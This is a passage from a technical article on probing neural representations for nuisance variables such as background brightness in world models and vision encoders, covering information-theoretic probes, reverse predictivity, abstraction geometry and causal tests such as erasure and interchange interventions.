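The natural response to these false lows is to use a more powerful probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* argues that anyone measuring the information in a representation should always use the best probe available. This position leads the paper to the awkward conclusion that the vectors a language model computes for a sentence contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the sentence itself.

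The same argument applies to any invertible encoder. The more powerful the probe, the closer its score comes to how well the nuisance can be predicted from the input itself, whichever encoder is used. In the earlier example of a colour packed into the digits of a number, a probe that extracts the right digits would score 1. So would a powerful enough probe on any other lossless encoding, including one from an untrained network. These scores wouldn't help anyone choose between the encoders, because they would depend only on the images.

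Even a very powerful probe can't prove that a nuisance is absent. *LEACE* notes that a representation could contain a variable in encrypted form, which no practical probe could decode. A low score therefore always depends on the kind of probe and the amount of data used. The replies to the dilemma differ in how they account for this.

**Usable information.** Xu and colleagues define usable information relative to a family of predictors, so a linear score of zero and a network score of 0.29 can both be correct. The choice of family therefore needs a reason. For a nuisance, a sensible choice is a probe about as powerful as the component that receives z. A linear probe is too weak if that component is a small network. If the component only computes distances, it may be better to measure the nuisance's effect on distances directly. This approach is limited because a low score for one family doesn't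 guarantee a low score for another, as Xu and colleagues' fairness experiments showed.

**Description length.** *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how much effort it takes to read a variable, as well as how accurately a probe can do it. In the paper's setup, a sender and a receiver both have the representations, but only the sender has the labels. The score is the number of bits needed to send the labels, including the bits needed to describe the probe.

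In the online version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first t₁ labels go without compression, at log₂ K bits each for K categories. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, use it to compress the next block, and retrain. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(nᵢ | zᵢ),

where the sum runs over all later labels and p comes from the probe trained on the preceding blocks. A variable that is easy to read after a few examples gives a short code. To apply this to background brightness, one could sort it into K levels.

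Voita and Titov tested the method on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech and control tasks, using a network with two hidden layers as the probe. These are the results for ELMo's first layer:

| Measure | Part of speech | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.5% | 91.9% |
| Code that describes the probe's weights, kilobits | 85 | 470 |
| Online code, kilobits | 96 | 515 |

The accuracies differ by less than six points, but both codes are more than five times as long for the control. Description length can therefore show whether a nuisance is easy to extract from the representation or whether a powerful probe needs many examples to extract it. But the result depends on the amount of data. With enough labels, learning the probe adds a negligible code length per label, and a sufficiently flexible probe again measures the information about the nuisance in the input.

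**A ladder of probes.** Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, recommend reporting the trade-off between a probe's complexity and its performance instead of a single score. For a nuisance, one could report scores for a linear probe, a quadratic probe, a small network and the strongest model available. The table shows what such a ladder would give for four encoders with unlimited data, if the nuisance is independent of the joint angle:

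| What z contains | Linear | Quadratic | One hidden layer of 100 ReLU units | Very large lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angle only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b and b·n | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Angle and nuisance in the digits of one number | 0.000001 | about 0 | about 0.1 at most | 1 |
| Joint angle and n separately | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first three encoders score nearly the same with a linear probe, and the last three score the same with the lookup table. The middle columns show that even a small network can recover the sign-flipped brightness, but only a very flexible one can recover the digits.

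More flexible probes need more data. A quadratic probe on 192 dimensions has 18,720 inputs, counting the coordinates, their squares and their products. A network can also score lower than a simpler probe on held-out data. With Mikulasch and Zenke's kNN encoder, the linear probe scored 0.39 on one of the object's position coordinates and the network scored 0.37.

One can test a probe's sensitivity by hiding a known variable in the frozen vectors. For example, one can draw a random number for each frame, flip its sign when the arm points left, and add the result to z along a random direction at a realistic size. If the network can't recover the original number with the available data, its low score for the real nuisance is weak evidence that the encoder dropped it.

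## What a high nuisance score leaves open

If a linear probe predicts the background brightness of unseen episodes far better than the joint angles alone do, the representation contains information about the background in linear form. Choosing a different probe can't change that, so in this respect a high score is firmer evidence than a low one. But a high score doesn't show whether training contributed to the result, or how much of the representation the background takes up. The encoder may also represent the two variables in a way that lets the joint angles be read without interference from the background, which some researchers call abstraction.

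### Random features make smooth variables readable

An encoder can get a high score without training if it is wide enough. Suppose it computes d features of a frame x, written ψ(x, ω₁) to ψ(x, ω_d), with random parameters ω that never change. Each feature might be the cosine of a random weighted sum of the pixels. For a broad class of smooth variables n, there are weights β such that

n(x) = average over ω of β(ω)·ψ(x, ω).

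A probe can approximate this average by giving feature i the weight β(ω_i)/d. Its prediction is then the mean of d random terms, so the expected squared error falls in proportion to 1/d. From this, Kutluozen and colleagues derive a sufficient number of features,

d = k·K²·B² / (ε·δ).

With that many randomly drawn features, the probability is at least 1 − δ that a linear probe can predict k variables with a total mean squared error of at most ε. K is the largest absolute value a feature can take, and B bounds the root mean square of β. B is small for a variable that depends on the frame in a simple way, such as average brightness, and larger for one that depends on fine detail.

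For example, 800 random features are enough for an R-squared of at least 0.95 in 90% of draws when there is one variable with variance 1 and K·B = 2. Doubling B raises the number to 3,200. Far fewer are often enough. In the earlier simulation, which passed two variables through an untrained network, about 100 units brought R-squared close to 1.

Untrained image encoders with more output dimensions also tend to score higher. Linear probes on randomly initialized versions of DINOv3 with 384, 768 and 1,024 output dimensions recovered positions in drawn scenes with an R-squared of 0.45, 0.66 and 0.74. These versions differ in more than width, so width may not explain the whole increase. An untrained ResNet-50 with 2,048 outputs scored 0.95, slightly above the trained version's 0.93.

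A nuisance score of 0.9 from a wide encoder may come from the architecture alone, so the score of an untrained encoder should be reported with it. Even then, the representation contains the nuisance information, and any later layer that reads z linearly can use it.

### Presence and prominence

In the earlier example of a tiny encoding, z = (s, 0.1·n), the nuisance R-squared is 1 although the nuisance accounts for only about 1% of the variance of z. Reverse predictivity measures that share by regressing the representation on the known variables. Muzellec and Kar (2025) developed the idea in *Reverse Predictivity* to compare neural networks with brains. The usual test measures how well a network's features predict the responses of neurons, and they added a test of how well the neurons of macaque monkeys predict the network's features.

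Kutluozen and colleagues put known variables in the place of the neurons. If v is the list of variables, W the best matrix of weights and μ the best intercept,

R²_rev = 1 − E|z − Wv − μ|² / E|z − E[z]|².

R²_rev is the share of the representation's total variance that is a linear function of v. It is also the share of the average squared distance between the vectors of two randomly drawn frames that comes from linear effects of v, which makes it relevant to planners that compare distances.

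The score has an upper limit that depends on the representation. A linear function of r variables can vary in at most r directions, and no r directions contain more variance than the first r principal components. If λ₁ is the variance along the first component, λ₂ along the second and so on, then

R²_rev ≤ C_r = (λ₁ + … + λ_r) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d).

Dividing R²_rev by this ceiling gives the fraction of the attainable share that the variables take.

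Spectral concentration describes where in the representation the variables lie. One takes the first r principal components, regresses each on v, and averages the r values of R-squared. The result is 1 if the leading directions of z are linear functions of v, and 0 if they have no linear relation to v. Here is how the measures treat the nuisance in four simple cases, where s, n and the other coordinates are independent and have variance 1:

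| Representation | Nuisance R² | R²_rev | Ceiling | Spectral concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (s, 0.1·n) | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 |
| (s, 0.9·n) | 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 |
| (0.1·s, n) | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 |
| n and 191 other coordinates | 1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | undefined |

The second row shows why one measure isn't enough. The nuisance accounts for almost half the variance, but spectral concentration is 0 because the joint angle accounts for slightly more.

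In the last row, all directions have the same variance, so there are no leading components. This case matters for LeWorldModel, whose regularizer pushes z towards equal variance in every direction. If the regularizer succeeded completely, R²_rev for a single variable would be the ordinary R-squared divided by the latent width. Dividing that by the ceiling would give back the ordinary R-squared, so reverse predictivity would add no information to the probe score.

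Reverse predictivity is not affine invariant. Rotating z or multiplying all of it by a constant doesn't change the score, but stretching z in one direction does, even if the next layer undoes the stretch. The score is therefore a poor measure of how much information two models retain, though it is a better indicator of what dominates distances within each model.

Kutluozen and colleagues used the two-variable simulation to test how training affects these scores. They trained some networks, each with 1,024 outputs, to predict the two variables through a final linear layer. Some of these were trained with weight decay, which penalizes the large weights needed to read a small encoding and so should push the variables into the dominant directions. The ordinary R² was 1.00 in every case, but R²_rev was 0.99 with weight decay, 0.78 without it and about 0.2 for an untrained network.

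The ceiling on R²_rev can hide such a difference. In the untrained network, the first two components held about 25% of the variance, so an R²_rev of 0.2 is about 80% of the ceiling. Reports should therefore give both the raw value and its ratio to the ceiling.

### What the measures show for DINOv3

The drawn scenes contain four people and two animals, whose positions make up 12 variables. Linear probes on the 768-dimensional version of DINOv3 recovered these positions with an average R² of 0.88. The positions explained only 18% of the representation's variance (R²_rev), compared with 2% for the untrained version. In one of the two drawing styles, the trained encoder's R²_rev was 0.21, about a third of the ceiling of 0.61, while the untrained encoder reached about a twentieth of the ceiling.

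Some of the unexplained four fifths of the representation still reflects position. Scenes of the same style differ in only 20 variables: the 12 positions and each person's facing direction and skin hue. The encoder is deterministic, so all the variance in its output across these scenes must come from those 20. Facing direction and hue account for some of the unexplained variance, but the rest has to come from nonlinear effects of position, including effects of several variables together, such as one figure hiding another. Reverse predictivity counts these nonlinear effects as unexplained.

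In larger models, the positions were easier to read but accounted for a smaller share of the variance. Between the smallest and largest versions of DINOv3, the ordinary R-squared rose from 0.86 to 0.91, while R²_rev fell from 0.26 to 0.17. If the positions had been nuisances, the two scores would have supported opposite conclusions about which model was more abstract.

Kutluozen and colleagues repeated the measurements on three sets of images from disentanglement research. dSprites contains flat white shapes, 3D Shapes contains single coloured objects in a plain room, and MPI3D contains realistic renderings of a robot arm. Each cell gives the trained DINOv3 first and the untrained one second, this time with a tuned ridge penalty:

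| Images | Ordinary R² | R²_rev | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn scenes | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 |
| dSprites | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 |
| MPI3D | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.42 |

On all three benchmarks, the untrained encoder has the higher R²_rev, probably because simple factors such as position, size and colour cause much of the pixel variation in these images, and a random encoder stays close to its input. On 3D Shapes, the factors explain 84% of the raw pixel variance, compared with 17% for the positions in the drawn scenes. A background that fills most of the frame would have the same effect, so a high R²_rev for background colour should be compared with an untrained baseline, just as an ordinary probe score should.

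The comparison between trained and untrained encoders also depends on how the variables are expressed as numbers. On 3D Shapes, the trained encoder's R²_rev was 0.56 lower than the untrained one's when hues were coded as sines and cosines and categories were left out, but 0.08 higher when each factor was coded as a single number. Results on photographs looked more like those on the drawn scenes. When the variables were 40 labelled attributes of celebrity portraits, trained encoders reached 28% to 36% of the ceiling and untrained ones reached 7% to 11%.

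### Abstraction as a consistent direction

As a third test, Kutluozen and colleagues measured how well position probes transfer between drawing styles. With features averaged over image patches, the correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.91 within a style and 0.65 across styles. For an untrained encoder, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.23. The test measures whether position lies along the same direction of z in both styles. It doesn't penalize an encoder for retaining style, even though style is a nuisance here.

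Neuroscientists had already made this the definition of an abstract variable. For *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys. On each trial a monkey saw one of four images and had to release a button or keep holding it. Two sets of rules, called contexts, determined the correct responses and the rewards, and the context switched without warning every 50 to 70 trials. The four images and two contexts made eight conditions.

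To test whether the neurons represented context in an abstract format, the researchers trained a linear classifier to tell the contexts apart in some conditions, such as the rewarded ones, and tested it in the others. They averaged its accuracy over the ways of dividing the conditions and called the result cross-condition generalization performance. Ordinary held-out testing is easier to pass because the training data include every condition.

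In the recordings, high ordinary accuracy did not guarantee high cross-condition performance. Shortly after the image appeared, a classifier could read the context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but cross-condition performance was at chance. Just before the image appeared, ordinary accuracy was similar in the anterior cingulate cortex, and cross-condition performance was about 80%.

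Bernardi and colleagues found that cross-condition performance was also lower on trials where the monkey made a mistake, by 0.07 to 0.11 depending on the area. Ordinary accuracy fell by 0.05 to 0.07 on those trials, but the uncertainty was much larger and the difference was not significant. The recordings therefore don't establish that the format of the information matters more for behaviour than its presence.

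The cosine score from *How are linear representations learned?* , introduced earlier, measures the same property without a classifier. For the robot arm, let u_dark be the average of z with the arm up minus the average with the arm down, both against a dark background, and let u_bright be the same difference against a bright one. The score is then

α = (u_dark · u_bright) / (|u_dark| |u_bright|).

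The paper connects this score to probe errors. If a probe reads z along u_dark and the test frames with bright backgrounds have roughly Gaussian scores, its error rate on them is about

Φ(−α·|u_bright| / 2σ),

where σ is the standard deviation of those scores within each arm position and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If |u_bright| is four times σ, the error rate is 2% for α = 1, 16% for α = 0.5 and 50% for α = 0. The formula assumes that one resets the probe's threshold to the midpoint of the bright frames. Cross-condition generalization keeps the old threshold, which makes it the stricter test.

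### The two senses can come apart

Let s be +1 when the arm is up and −1 when it is down, and let n be +1 for a bright background and −1 for a dark one, independently of s. The table compares four encoders. The last column gives the accuracy of a classifier for s that was fitted on dark frames and applied to bright ones:

| z | Relevant R² | Nuisance R² | α | Accuracy on the new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
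| s | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| (s, n) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| (s + 3n, n) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| (s, s·n) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The second encoder is perfect in the geometric sense and retains the nuisance completely. Adding any number of further nuisances, each in its own coordinate, would not lower α or the transfer accuracy. Bernardi and colleagues draw the same distinction between clusters, which retain only one variable, and a square, where two variables lie along perpendicular sides and both are abstract.

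The third encoder contains the same information as the second, and a probe fitted on both backgrounds would recover s perfectly. But in the dark frames the second coordinate never changes, so the classifier learns to use only the first, with a threshold of −3. Against a bright background, the first coordinate is 2 or 4, so the classifier always predicts that the arm is up. The cosine score does not detect this failure because the arm still moves z in the same direction.

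The fourth encoder has an ideal pair of linear scores but a bad format. Raising the arm moves z along (1, 1) when the background is bright and along (1, −1) when it is dark, so a probe trained in one condition is useless in the other. A linear nuisance score of zero therefore doesn't guarantee that raising the arm moves z in a consistent direction. Discarding the nuisance altogether does guarantee this, because z then can't change with the background.

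### Object recognition without discarding

Primates recognize objects through a series of visual areas, with V4 in the middle and the inferior temporal cortex (IT) near the end. When macaques view objects in front of cluttered backgrounds, linear decoders read position, size and pose more accurately from IT than from V4, even though these properties don't affect what an object is. IT also supports better recognition than V4. Artificial networks trained to categorize photographs show the same pattern from layer to layer.

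The format also improves from V4 to IT. *How are linear representations learned?* reports a higher cosine score in IT than in V4 for two properties of objects, whether they are natural and whether they have limbs. Linear classifiers for these properties also transferred better in IT.

Lindsey and Issa (2024), in *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks*, measured discarding and separation side by side. Let V_n be the variance in the responses when only the nuisance changes, and V_all the variance when everything does. Then

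invariance = 1 − V_n / V_all

factorization = 1 − V_n(shared) / V_n,

where V_n(shared) is the part of V_n that falls within the directions used by the other variables. (They define these as the principal components that hold 90% of the variance the other variables cause.) Invariance is high when the nuisance has little effect on the responses. Factorization is high when its effect, whatever its size, stays out of the way. For the encoder (s, n), the factorization of n is 1. For (s + 3n, n) it is 0.1, because nine tenths of the variance due to the background lies along the direction that encodes the arm.

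V_n includes nonlinear effects, unlike reverse predictivity. It requires images in which only one variable changes, which a simulator can supply.

Both invariance and factorization rose from V4 to IT. To test whether factorization matters, Lindsey and Issa altered the recorded responses, rotating the average responses to the 64 objects so that the differences between objects lay along the directions in which responses to a single object varied. This left invariance unchanged, but the accuracy of a linear classifier for the objects fell sharply in both areas. The effect of a nuisance on a classifier thus depends on the directions in which it changes the responses, as well as on how much it changes them.

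They then computed the same measures for many artificial networks, trained with and without labels. Trained networks had higher factorization than an untrained ResNet-50 for background, lighting, object pose and camera viewpoint. Their invariance was typically higher for background and lighting but lower for pose and viewpoint, so training made the representations more sensitive to two variables that don't affect an object's identity. Networks with higher factorization also predicted neural responses and behaviour better, but networks with higher invariance to pose and viewpoint didn't. These are correlations across existing networks, so they don't show that separating pose from identity makes a network resemble the brain.

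### When each sense matters

For some purposes, a representation should retain every variable. In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) count a representation as a world model if it recovers all the variables behind the data, including colour and lighting, up to a linear map. By this standard, a nuisance R-squared of 1 is a success. They prove that if the representation is a rotated copy of the true variables, planning with it gives the same actions and cost as planning with the variables themselves.

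The proof requires a cost that stays the same under every rotation, which excludes the tasks for which nuisances matter. If a cost depends on the joint angle but not on the background, it changes when a rotation mixes the two. Only a cost that gives all variables equal weight meets the condition. For a planner that measures distance over all of z, the discarding sense is the right one. It should be combined with a measure of prominence, because a nuisance with 1% of the variance will seldom change which plan comes closest to the goal.

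The geometric sense matters more when a separate component learns to read the variable it needs. A reward model fitted to z in a laboratory with white walls has to work in one with grey walls, and it will if z encodes the arm's position along the same direction in both and wall colour along a different one. The geometric sense also suits an encoder that serves several tasks. Camera viewpoint is a nuisance for naming an object but essential for picking it up, so an encoder that discarded it would be useless for the second task. The natural test is to fit the relevant probe on some values of the nuisance and score it on others, keeping its threshold unchanged.

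If the aim is to hide a variable, storing it in a consistent direction or giving it a small share of the variance doesn't help. Anyone with a least-squares probe and enough labelled examples can still read a patient's identity from a representation that keeps it in its own perpendicular direction, with a thousandth of the variance. The ordinary nuisance score is the relevant measure for this purpose, however prominent the variable is and whether or not training put it there.

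## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

If a linear probe can read the background brightness from z, a later layer could read it too, but that doesn't mean any later layer does. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a small network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. Its three hidden units compute i + j, i + j + k and k. The output layer copies the second unit and gives the other two a weight of zero. A probe recovers i + j perfectly from the first unit and k perfectly from the third, but changing the values of those two units wouldn't affect the output.

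A unit that encodes background brightness could have no effect on the model's output. Its probe score would not show this, because fitting a probe involves only z and the variable, not the layers after z. Testing for causal use requires changing the encoded variable and checking whether the output changes.

### Models encode variables they don't need

Early evidence came from language models. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one training set, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A second training set had the same number of examples but mixed tenses. Probes predicted the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy for one of the encoders trained on the past-tense set and 82.9% for its counterpart trained on the mixed set, compared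 with 50% by chance. Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors. With randomly initialized ones, the accuracies were 63.1% and 63.8%.

In a second experiment, the task was to compare the first letters of two strings, and the researchers inserted an irrelevant letter at random into half of the strings. Probes could still detect that letter with accuracy well above chance. Narrower encoders retained less information about it and did the task equally well.

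These results show that a model can encode a variable it doesn't need, but they don't show that the variable has no effect on the output. An encoder that has seen only past-tense sentences never learned to ignore tense, so its judgements might change arbitrarily on present-tense ones. The same could happen to a robot-arm model trained on images with a single background.

### Erasing the variable

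Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by removing a property from the internal vectors of the language model BERT and measuring how its word predictions changed. They found that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance for the task. For the background brightness, the test would go as follows:

1. Fit a linear probe to z and divide its weights by their length to get a direction ŵ.
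2. Remove that direction, replacing z with z − (z·ŵ)ŵ.
3. Fit a new probe to the edited vectors. If it can still predict the brightness, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does better than guessing.
4. Run the rest of the model on the edited vectors and compare its outputs with the original ones.
5. Do the same with random subspaces of equal dimension, because removing any large part of z can disrupt the model.

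Many studies remove one direction and skip step 3. *Refit the Probe* shows why this is a mistake, using small sequence models trained on three tasks. After one probe direction was removed, a new probe was as accurate as the old one. The scores were 1.000 before and after removal in one case, and 0.987 before and 0.988 after in another.

In the simplest case, the model stores a variable y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that copy ruins the output if later layers read it and changes nothing if they read the second. Neither result shows whether the model needs y, because the second copy of y remains.

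Removing more directions reversed the conclusion. On two of the tasks, removing a single direction had lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%. Removing up to 100 of the 128 dimensions eliminated 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing random subspaces of the same size eliminated at most 4%. One model still solved its task after the removal of 23 directions left a new probe at chance, as one would hope for a nuisance.

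The random control matters most when the subspace is large. On the third task, reporting how deeply brackets are nested, removing 100 random dimensions eliminated 59% of a transformer's above-chance accuracy. The comparison was much clearer with 32 dimensions, because removing the probe's subspace eliminated 83% of that accuracy and removing random subspaces eliminated 4%.

Random directions should also match the probe direction in the variance of z along them. If a probe is trained on standardized coordinates, converting its weights back to the original coordinates can give a direction along which z hardly varies. Removing such a direction does little, whether or not the model uses the variable. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) also removes a direction that failed an earlier validation test, as another control. If that changes behaviour too,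 the edit is probably disturbing the model generally.

For a single variable, the *LEACE* edit described earlier makes step 3 unnecessary. It subtracts along the covariance between z and the variable instead of along the probe's weights, so it would remove both copies of y at once. Either method can leave nonlinear encodings behind.

### Erasure can damage a model that ignored the nuisance

Correlated nuisances cause the opposite error. Suppose that z = (s, m), where s is the joint angle and m is the background brightness n plus noise, that n and the noise both have variance 1, and that n has a correlation of 0.6 with s. The model uses only the first coordinate. Because the angle helps to predict the brightness, the best linear probe for n has weights in the proportion 0.60 to 0.64 on the two coordinates. Removing that direction changes the first coordinate from s to

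0.53·s − 0.50·m.

A model that had ignored the background now depends on it and gets the angle wrong. Someone who saw its performance fall would wrongly conclude that it had always used the background.

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe for a nuisance can give weight to correlated task features even when the nuisance has its own features that predict it perfectly. The proof covers max-margin classifiers, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. Such a classifier may use the task features because doing so increases that distance.

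They tested the problem on classifiers they had trained with the nuisance held constant, so the classifiers had no reason to rely on it. In one task, the classifier had to detect number words, and sentence length was the nuisance. As they removed more directions for length, accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Stopping early didn't solve the problem. At one level of correlation, when accuracy began to drop, changing the sentence length moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before any removal.

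In a simulator, one can largely avoid this error by drawing the brightness independently of the arm when fitting the probe. In the example above, the probe would then put no weight on s.

### What erasure found in bracket and puzzle models

To close a bracket correctly, the two-layer transformers of Sharma and colleagues have to find the most recent one that is still open and match its type. Besides the nesting depth, probes could read the distance between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms. Removing the direction for depth had no effect on the harder versions of the task. For distance, Sharma and colleagues removed subspaces of increasing size and measured the change in accuracy on bracket pairs at least 10 positions apart:

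| Dimensions removed (of 64) | Distance subspace | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | −0.197 |
| 4 | −0.006 | −0.301 |
| 8 | −0.015 | −0.485 |
| 16 | −0.316 | −0.625 |
| 32 | −0.458 | −0.751 |

Random subspaces did more damage at every size. By contrast, blocking the model's attention to the matching open bracket lowered accuracy by 0.967, while blocking a random connection lowered it by 0.014.

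But the model does seem to use the distance directions in its attention mechanism, which compares query and key vectors to determine how much weight each token gets. When Sharma and colleagues removed the same directions from those vectors, attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. Removing them from the output of the final block, where the probes were applied, may have done so little because the model had already attended to the bracket by then. An erasure result therefore applies only to the place in the model where the directions were removed. In a world model, the edit should change z before the predictor and planner receive it.

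Depth mattered greatly in *Refit the Probe* and not at all here, but the models there had to output the depth. These had to choose the type of a closing bracket, which doesn't depend on depth.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) studied a model that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states, a slow one and a fast one. On Sudoku, linear probes on the slow state detected violations of the row, column and box rules with about 88% accuracy. Removing the probe directions had about as little effect as removing random directions. Setting the whole slow state to zero at every step lowered the share of correct cells by 19.3 percentage points, so the model does depend on that state.

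Each of these removals deleted only one direction, so copies of the same information may have remained. A second test also suggests that the information is spread widely. Rodrigues and Kang used a sparse autoencoder, which represents each state as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Removing the 50 most active features lowered performance by 3.6 points, compared with 3.4 points for 50 random features.

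Removing a single direction sometimes has a clear effect. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), removing the direction that a probe used to tell true statements from false ones changed a language model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements. Removing 16 random sparse-autoencoder features changed it on 0.7%. The comparison is imperfect because the two edits differ in size.

A test of whether the model uses a direction has to measure the model's behavior, not just the probe's score. *Reading the Room* (2026) tested a direction that encodes confusion in a recurrent world model. Removing it lowered the probe's score by 0.586, while 50 random directions of matched scale changed the score by about 0.001 on average. But removing it did not affect next-step prediction error more than random directions did in any of five separately trained models.

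To test whether a model uses a nuisance such as the background, it is better to count how many predictions or chosen actions change when the nuisance is erased than to rely on the change in accuracy. Erasing the background could improve accuracy if relying on it was causing errors, and average accuracy might not change at all if the erasure corrects some predictions and makes others wrong.

### Swapping the value between two inputs

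Geiger and colleagues use a less destructive test, the interchange intervention, which replaces part of one input's representation with the corresponding part from another input. Suppose a network adds three numbers by first computing i + j. If it processes (1, 2, 3) but its value of i + j is swapped for the one from (4, 5, 6), it should output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. In their constructed network, swapping the idle unit leaves the output at 6. The swap tests a specific prediction about the output, whereas erasure shows only that something changed.

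Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, adapted the swap to a single probe direction. They trained networks to predict the next state of a physical system and probed them for quantities that physics conserves, such as energy. If z is the representation of one state and z′ that of another, the donor, the edited vector is

z + ŵ(ŵ·z′ − ŵ·z).

This replaces only the component along ŵ. They then ran the rest of the network and measured

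τ = correlation between Δg and Δφ,

where Δφ is the difference in energy between the donor and the original state, and Δg is the resulting change in some number computed from the output. τ is close to 1 if the output consistently follows the donor's energy and 0 if there is no linear relation. Since it is a correlation, it doesn't depend on the units of either quantity. As controls, Liao and Cao repeated the swap with a random direction and with a direction from a probe fitted to shuffled labels. Both should give a τ of about 0.

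In a second version, they trained a new output head on the same frozen features to predict something that depends on the conserved quantity. For the pendulum, this was the highest angle of its swing. Some of their results were as follows:

| System and quantity | Probe R² | τ, next state | τ, new head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Central force, angular momentum | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
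| Planetary orbit, energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.39 |
| Poseidon-B, kinetic energy | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.85 |
| Spring and wave, momentum | 0.98 | −0.71 | 1.00 |

Poseidon-B is a pretrained model of fluid flow with 158 million parameters. In the first four rows, the quantity is easy to read, but swapping it has no consistent effect on the predicted next state. The new head does use the quantity, although the features are the same.

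Momentum is different because it is a linear function of the velocities that the network outputs. Changing the direction that encodes momentum therefore changes the output directly, whether or not the network uses momentum to compute anything else. The same problem arises in world models when a model predicts the next latent state and that state includes the background, because swapping the brightness will then change the predicted brightness. Testing whether the nuisance affects anything relevant requires measuring the predicted joint angle or the chosen action.

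τ could be zero even if the swap changed every prediction, for example if a brighter background raised the predicted angle in half the frames and lowered it in the other half. A tiny effect, on the other hand, gets a τ of 1 if it is perfectly consistent. Reporting the average absolute change alongside τ, for both the probe direction and random directions, would cover both cases.

Second copies are a problem for swaps too, because the model may read a copy that still has the old value. Liao and Cao found that their networks encoded the conserved quantities redundantly, so they treat the positive τ values as lower bounds. Swapping a whole state avoids this problem but also changes everything else in that state. On mazes, Rodrigues and Kang could read from both the slow and the fast state whether the model had found a valid path, with 96% and 92% accuracy at the last step. Despite these similar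 accuracies, swapping in the fast state from another maze destroyed 43% to 56% of valid paths from the fifth step onwards, while swapping the slow state had little effect until the last step.

Swapping whole vectors can also give strong evidence that a model makes little use of them. Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, tested models that produce extra latent vectors while reasoning about an image. Accuracy changed by at most 2.6 points when they swapped these vectors for those of another example, and by at most 4.2 when they replaced them with zeros or added noise. The models therefore largely bypassed the vectors, even though training had pushed the vectors to match parts of the image.

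### Shifting along the probe direction

A third test adds a multiple of the probe direction to z, as if turning the brightness up or down, and measures how the output changes. Zhang used this test to study the world models IRIS and DIAMOND. IRIS converts each game frame into 16 discrete tokens and predicts the tokens that follow. Zhang shifted its fifth-layer vectors along the probe directions for the ball and paddle positions in Breakout and measured the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions, which is zero when they are identical. The divergence grew with the size of the shift, with a correlation of about 0.97 for each position. At the largest shift, 40 units, the divergence was 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball.

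Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations. The shifts did change the predictions, but the correlation between shift size and KL divergence adds little evidence. For small shifts in almost any direction, KL divergence grows with the square of the shift, and evenly spaced numbers starting at zero have a correlation of 0.97 with their squares. A random direction that affected the output at all could therefore produce the same correlation. The size of the effect would be more informative, but the study doesn't compare it with the effect of shifts in random directions.

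The shift should also stay within the range found in real frames. If the probe's reading varies by at most 5 units across real frames and the edit changes it by 50, the later layers receive vectors unlike any that real frames produce, and their response gives little evidence of how the model normally works. Even a small shift can produce an impossible combination, such as a bright sky with the shadows of a night scene.

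There is a further problem with the direction itself, because a probe's weights show how to read a variable from z, which isn't necessarily how the encoder writes it. Take the earlier encoder z = (s + 3n, n), with s and n independent. The probe for n reads the second coordinate, so its direction is (0, 1). Adding 1 along it gives

(s + 3n, n + 1).

This is the vector for a frame with brightness n + 1 and joint angle s − 3. The edit has also changed the angle, which could account for any change in the output. Changing only the brightness requires adding (3, 1), the covariance between z and n divided by the variance of n. The same correction applies to swaps. After any edit, probes for the relevant variables should give the same readings as before.

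*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard for world models. After a single edit, the model should predict the sequence of events that fits the new value. This sequence should differ from those it predicts after no edit, a random edit or an edit towards the wrong target.

### Changing the nuisance in the input

In a simulator, the most direct test, which needs no probe, is to render the same scene with two different backgrounds, run the whole model on both, and compare the predicted angles or the chosen actions. Kumar and colleagues ran the same kind of test on their number-word task by changing the length of a sentence and measuring the change in the predicted probability.

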